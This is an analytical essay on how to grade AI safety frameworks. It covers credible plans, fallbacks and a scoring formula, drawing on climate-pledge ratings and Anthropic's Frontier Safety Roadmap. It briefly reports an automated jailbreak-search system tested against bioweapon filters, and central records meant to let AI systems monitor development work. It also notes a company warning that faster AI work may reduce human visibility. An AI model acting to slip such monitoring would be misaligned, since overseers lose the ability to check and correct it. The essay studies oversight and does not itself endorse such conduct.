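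The plan also needs a budget and an owner. Committing money and staff shows that the company has given up something else to pursue the goal, and outsiders can later compare the budget with what the company spent. The owner is a named person who is accountable for the result and can get departments with other priorities to cooperate. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer played this role for the ASL-3 filters.

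A sensible developer also prepares for the plan to fail. Interim safeguards protect the model until the promised one is finished. For example, a company that hasn't reached SL5 might give far fewer employees access to the weights, or keep its most capable model off the public internet. If the developer states its fallback in advance, managers don't have to decide whether to pause when commercial pressure is at its worst.

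Someone outside the company has to check that the site exists and that the company spent the money as it said it would. These checks let a grader believe the rest of the plan, though they don't protect the weights by themselves. Milestones, money and an owner make the safeguard more likely to arrive on time, while interim safeguards and the fallback determine how much protection there is if it doesn't.

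### How analysts rate climate pledges

Climate analysts have had to work out how far to believe governments' distant promises about greenhouse gases. Many countries have a net-zero target, a date by which they promise to remove as much greenhouse gas from the air as they emit, often 2050 or later. In 2023 Joeri Rogelj, a climate scientist at Imperial College London, and colleagues rated the credibility of 35 of these targets in the journal *Science*.

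Rogelj and colleagues rated their confidence in governments' climate targets by considering whether each target was legally binding, whether the government had a credible plan for carrying it out, and whether current policies would already push emissions down over the next decade. About 90 per cent of the targets earned only "lower" or "much lower" confidence. The researchers' median estimate of global warming by 2100 was 2.6°C if they counted only the policies already in place and 1.7°C if they assumed that governments would keep every pledge. The estimate therefore varied by 0.9°C depending on how much credit they gave to promises.

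Governments find it hardest to bluff about the direction of their current policy, because analysts can measure emissions. A grader could similarly check whether an AI company's security has improved since last year, but only with an auditor's help.

Climate Action Tracker rates governments' targets separately from the policies they have adopted, so readers can see when a country has promised a lot and done little. It also gives each country an overall rating, but that rating leaves out net-zero targets, which it assesses separately. A grader of safety frameworks could treat SL5 the same way, reporting what a company says it will eventually need beside a mark for what it is doing now.

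The European Union has written tests for a credible plan into law. Directive 2024/825, which has applied since 27 September 2026, covers environmental claims that companies make to consumers. For example, a company advertising that it will be climate neutral by 2040 must have public commitments in a "detailed and realistic implementation plan" with measurable targets, dates, and supporting details such as how resources will be allocated. An independent expert must verify the plan regularly, and consumers must be able to see the findings. Otherwise, the claim counts as misleading if it would probably influence what people buy.

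The directive does not cover safety frameworks, and it is too recent to have much of an enforcement record. Its list also omits interim safeguards and fallback plans. These matter more for AI, because a company that misses a climate target by a year can still cut the emissions later, but a company whose model weights are stolen cannot get them back.

### Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap

Anthropic began publishing a Frontier Safety Roadmap when it dropped its pause commitment in February 2026. The roadmap lists goals in security, safeguards against misuse, alignment and policy, most with target dates. Anthropic's policy requires it to keep such a list, but not to reach the goals. The company called its approach "nonbinding but publicly-declared" and said it would openly grade its own progress. It can change any goal, though it says it will "strive to avoid" making one less ambitious simply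 because it cannot achieve it.

By late November 2026, six goals had come due, and Anthropic had finished a seventh early. The table draws on the company's own reports, collected in *Previous goals* (2026).

| Goal | Due | What Anthropic reported |
|---|---|---|
| Start one to three "moonshot" projects on extreme security | 1 April | Started two |
| Report on how keeping more customer data could help to detect misuse | 1 April | Finished on 29 March; decided in May not to set a follow-up goal |
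| Policy proposals for governments | 1 July | Announced on 8 July that its Advanced AI Framework fulfilled the goal |
| Inventory of what extreme security would need | 15 May, later moved to 30 September | "Broadly achieved", with little work on physical security |
| Prototype for checking that a model's outputs come from a particular set of weights | 30 September | Built, and running on live systems |
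| Systematic checks that Claude follows its written principles | 1 October | Partly done, then retired |
| Automated search for jailbreaks that outperforms outside bug hunters | 1 January 2027 | Finished on 6 October 2026 |

By Anthropic's account, it met five of the six goals that had fallen due, one of them after a postponement, and partly met the sixth. That is a good record, but some of the goals were easy. Anthropic had said it was "highly confident" of meeting both April goals, and one of those required it only to choose some projects and start them.

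The jailbreak goal was harder, and Anthropic had only moderate confidence in it because it was a research problem and progress might be hard to predict. The company compared its automated system with people competing for bounties, using eight questions and three generations of the filters that block help with biological weapons. The system beat the best human entry in 23 of the 24 combinations and tied in the other. It took a day or two, while the bounty programme had taken weeks or months. Anthropic hoped that such a system would help it stay ahead of state-backed teams trying to get round its filters. But these results don't show that the filters would stop a state, since finding a weakness is easier than fixing it.

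The security inventory is the closest thing in the Roadmap to a plan for SL5. When Anthropic postponed it in May, the company wrote that early discussions had left it sceptical that isolated networks would be feasible within the next year or two. By October it had built trial environments to measure how much isolation would slow its work, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. So the project produced evidence about whether the safeguard is feasible, which helps a grader even if the safeguard is years away. But Anthropic had put off the physical controls, which are a large part of SL5. Its original list of candidate projects also included continuous vetting of staff in high-risk jobs and a study of keeping weights encrypted throughout development, but Anthropic made neither a moonshot project.

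A grader also has to watch for changes in a plan's wording. Anthropic originally planned to update the public version of Claude's principles within 90 days of relevant internal changes. In July, in what it called a clarification, it said the 90 days would start when it deploys a model trained on the changed principles, so it can now take longer to do the same task.

In October Anthropic (2026) set out five current goals:

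- policy proposals on outside evaluators working inside AI companies, due on 15 December 2026
- automated investigations of attacks that misuse its models, due on 1 January 2027
- "eyes on everything", meaning central records of all critical AI development work, which AI systems then search for threats, also due on 1 January
- proposals for how governments could control the pace of AI development, or an explanation of why it has none to offer, due on 15 January
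- most of a long list of general security improvements, due on 1 July 2027

Anthropic says it is still considering which alignment goals would be most useful, so its plan has no dated milestone for alignment, the safeguard where the science is furthest behind.

An if-then commitment is triggered by what a model can do, but these dates are fixed, so the plan can be on schedule and still too late. Anthropic (2026) wrote in its May version that its systems might be able to automate or greatly speed up research "as soon as early 2027", and that it expected to have met most of its goals by then. It announced on 10 November that it had met the threshold, seven weeks before "eyes on everything" was due. In the same filing, Zinner reports, the company warned investors that as Claude speeds up its work it "may lose visibility across certain processes". The "eyes on everything" records are meant to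 reduce that risk. Anthropic based its announcement on the models it expects to build, so it may still finish the records before the danger arrives.

### Who marks the Roadmap

GovAI's Williams and Freund praised the Roadmap because it makes Anthropic's plans easier to assess. Its goals are concrete and near-term, whereas the old policy set broad standards for the most capable models. This makes Williams and Freund more confident that Anthropic is working towards what it recommends to the whole industry.

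They also objected that Anthropic sets the goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of the public version, so it is "grading its own homework". They suggested that it could at least commit to a minimum level of staffing or investment for the Roadmap, which they thought would be a relatively small burden.

The Roadmap falls furthest short of the tests for a credible plan on funding. The archived goals, which give the fullest wording, have neither budgets nor named owners, although the Responsible Scaling Officer must ensure that the policy as a whole has sufficient resources. Wang and Soni (2026) report in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* that the company did not disclose in its prospectus how much it spends on safety research, and said that the returns on its safety investments were unclear. Anthropic had said earlier in September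 that about 6 per cent of the computing power it used for AI research went to safety in a sample week in July. A grader cannot tell from one week's company-wide figure whether any particular goal has enough staff.

The Roadmap does not set out what happens if the goals are late. The interim safeguard is the ASL-3 protection Anthropic already has. If Anthropic misses a goal or changes the Roadmap, its policy requires it to say so in its next risk report but does not require it to pause.

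In October 2024, Anthropic listed four ways it had not fully followed the first version of its policy, including tests that left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model. It concluded that all four posed minimal risk. A company that assesses its own compliance can report its failures honestly and still be too lenient in judging how much they matter.

Outside reviewers have been stricter. Anthropic argued in February 2026 that the risk from its models automating research was very low, but METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the company's report did not adequately support that conclusion. In November METR said that the public version of the August report understated how much Anthropic's progress had sped up, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.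 METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it free access to their models. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, acknowledged that the company's redactions make it harder for others to check METR's work.

These reviews dealt with the risk from automated research. They did not test whether Anthropic had met its Roadmap goals, so readers have only the company's word that they were "broadly achieved". The yearly outside review covers only whether the company followed its procedures. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company's mission, may also ask for an external review of a risk report, but Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not done so for the August report.

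The threshold announcement may help by triggering the policy's rule on outside review of redacted risk reports. The reviewers must have no financial interest in the company, and they can publish criticism as long as they keep its secrets. Since risk reports have to cover missed goals, an outsider may soon be able to check some of Anthropic's reporting on its own performance.

### A worked comparison

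Suppose two developers expect to build the same dangerous model. One has an ambitious framework that requires SL5, and the other has a modest one that requires a much weaker standard, which that developer can almost certainly meet. The numbers in this example are invented.

Let *e* be the protection a framework gives if the developer keeps its promise, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Let *p* be the chance that the developer delivers the safeguard by the time the model arrives. The ambitious framework has *e* = 0.9 and *p* = 0.2, and the modest one has *e* = 0.5 and *p* = 0.9.

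A grader who looks only at the promises gives the ambitious framework 0.9 and the modest one 0.5. Averaging *e* and *p* reverses the order, with 0.55 for the ambitious framework and 0.70 for the modest one. But an average is a poor rule, because a developer that promised almost nothing (*e* = 0.1) and was certain to deliver it (*p* = 1) would score 0.55, the same as the developer trying to reach SL5.

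Multiplying the numbers avoids this problem, because a promise then counts only as far as the developer is likely to keep it. The ambitious framework scores 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 and the modest one 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. But multiplication assumes that there is no protection at all when the safeguard is late, which depends on what the developer does next. Let *f* be the protection under the fallback. The score is then

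*p* × *e* + (1 − *p*) × *f*

If both developers continue with ordinary security, *f* might be 0.1. The ambitious framework then scores 0.18 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26, and the modest one scores 0.45 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.46. In the table, the modest framework stays at 0.46 and only the ambitious one's score changes.

| The ambitious developer... | *p* | *f* | Score | Beats the modest framework's 0.46? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
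| Carries on if SL5 is late | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.26 | No |
| Has strong interim safeguards | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.58 | Yes |
| Is certain to pause | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.90 | Yes |
| Has a funded plan, but carries on if SL5 is late | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.42 | No |

The certain pause scores 0.90 because the developer is equally well protected whether it delivers SL5 or stops. This assumes the pause covers existing weights as well as release.

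Let *q* be the chance that the company pauses. The protection *f* is 0.9 if it pauses and 0.1 if it doesn't, so on average *f* = 0.1 + 0.8*q*, and the ambitious framework scores 0.26 + 0.64*q*. This is more than 0.46 when *q* is above about 0.31, so the ambitious promise is better if the company has a chance of roughly one in three or more of honouring its pause clause.

The funded plan doubles the chance of delivery, which raises the score from 0.26 to 0.42, so it earns 0.16. In general, a plan earns the increase in *p* multiplied by the difference between *e* and *f*, here 0.2 × 0.8. With interim safeguards at 0.5, the same plan would earn 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08. If the developer were certain to pause, the plan would earn nothing, because the pause would give as much protection as SL5.

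A plan can also make a pause more believable, so the last result is less unfair to the developer than it looks. A company is more likely to stop for six months while it finishes an isolated site than to stop indefinitely. Suppose the chance of a pause without a plan is 0.2, which gives the ambitious framework a score of 0.39. If the plan raises both *p* and *q* to 0.4, the score becomes 0.61. A grader who marks the plan and the pause clause separately would underestimate their combined value.

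The developer could also promise SL5 and adopt the modest standard as its interim safeguard. If it has the same 0.9 chance of delivering that standard, its fallback is worth 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.46. Its total score is then 0.55, which is higher than either framework scores with ordinary security as its fallback.

The formula also gives sensible scores for the changes that existing rubrics handle badly. If the ambitious developer deleted the SL5 requirement without replacing it, its score would fall from 0.26 to 0.1. If it instead made the requirement stricter without a plan, so that *e* rose to 0.95 but *p* fell to 0.1, its score would fall to 0.19.

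In this example, the most important factor is what the developer does when the safeguard is late. A better fallback can raise the ambitious framework from 0.26 to 0.90, while a plan that doubles the chance of delivery raises it only to 0.42. A grader with limited time should read the fallback before the plan.

### Guessing the numbers

The formula's main weakness is that graders have to guess *p*, *q* and *f*. Suppose one careful grader puts the chances that SL5 will be ready and that the company will pause at 10 per cent each, while another puts them at 30 and 60 per cent. The first gives the ambitious framework 0.25 and the second gives it 0.68. The modest framework scores 0.46, so they disagree about which framework is better. Reporting the total to two decimal places would hide how much of it depends on the graders' opinions.

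Some evidence can narrow the range. For *p*, a grader can survey people who build secure systems about dates and costs. Anthropic also states its confidence in each of its goals. Collman and colleagues want developers to do this for their safeguards, but with probabilities instead of words. Over time a grader could check whether the company usually meets the goals in which it has "high confidence". The early evidence is mixed, and there are too few goals to judge by. Anthropic finished the jailbreak system early despite only moderate confidence, but fell short on its alignment goal, where its confidence was mostly high.

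Money set aside to survive a long pause would be better evidence about *q* than the short pauses of 2026. To estimate *f*, the grader needs to know how good the company's security is today, and outsiders generally don't know that.

Graders could publish their estimates as ranges, with their reasons, and report the point at which the ranking changes, which is 0.31 in the example. A grader who is unsure whether *q* is 0.5 or 0.7 can still rank the ambitious framework first, because both values are well above that point. A grader who thinks *q* is between 0.1 and 0.5 should say that the evidence doesn't settle the order. Readers who think the grader is too trusting can use their own number.

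### Cheap plans and old credit

Critics can object that a plan takes little effort, since a few employees can write a convincing one in a week. A company that knows graders reward plans will make sure it has one. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic promises to make a good argument for safety and then decides for itself what counts as a good argument. A company that sets its own milestones has the same freedom and can choose ones it has nearly reached.

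The formula gives some protection against this, because a plan earns credit only if it changes the grader's estimate of *p*. Choosing and starting a project should hardly change that estimate, while a working isolated site should change it a lot. But good writing impresses graders too, so they also need a cap. They could give a plan half its credit until an outsider has confirmed at least one milestone that was hard to reach. The funded plan in the example would then raise the ambitious framework's score from 0.26 to 0.34, and to 0.42 after that confirmation. Graders could also refuse to put *p* above 0.5 for any safeguard that nobody has yet built. The ambitious developer could then score at most 0.50, however good its plan, unless it improved its fallback.

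Another objection is that after work on a plan has stopped, readers still remember its high mark and the company can go on quoting it. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* described in May 2025 how one milestone disappeared. In 2023 Anthropic had committed to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. When it released its first ASL-3 model, it had set capability thresholds for ASL-4 but not the detailed tests the original commitment called for. A spokesperson said the 2023 policy was outdated. The company had changed the commitment in a later version, but its main page of past versions did not mention the change, and readers had to find it in a linked document that marked the differences.

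Graders should therefore keep their own dated list of milestones, and every plan's credit should expire after a set period, say a year, unless the company can show new results. If the company missed a milestone, it would lose the credit immediately, and the ambitious framework would go back from 0.42 to 0.26.

A missed milestone should not push a company below the score it would have had with no plan, because its lawyers would then advise it never to publish a date. Anthropic has already chosen not to set a dated goal for its work on data retention, because it thought other internal processes would provide enough pressure. A fairer penalty for a missed date is to be more sceptical of the company's next plan, and raise *p* by less than for a company that has kept to its schedule.

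Companies will sometimes miss a date for a good reason, and Anthropic may have been right to put general security improvements ahead of its inventory, but the grader doesn't have to settle that. It could suspend the inventory's credit from 15 May, restore most of it once an outsider had confirmed the October results, and restore the rest once the company had done the physical security work. The goal on Claude's principles would lose its credit on the day Anthropic retired it, except for the parts the company still carries out and reports.

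The "eyes on everything" goal will be a harder test, because Anthropic's policy lists these records among its responses to the threshold the company has now met. If the records are not in place on 1 January 2027, a grader using these rules would withdraw the credit that day, even if Anthropic had a good reason for the delay.
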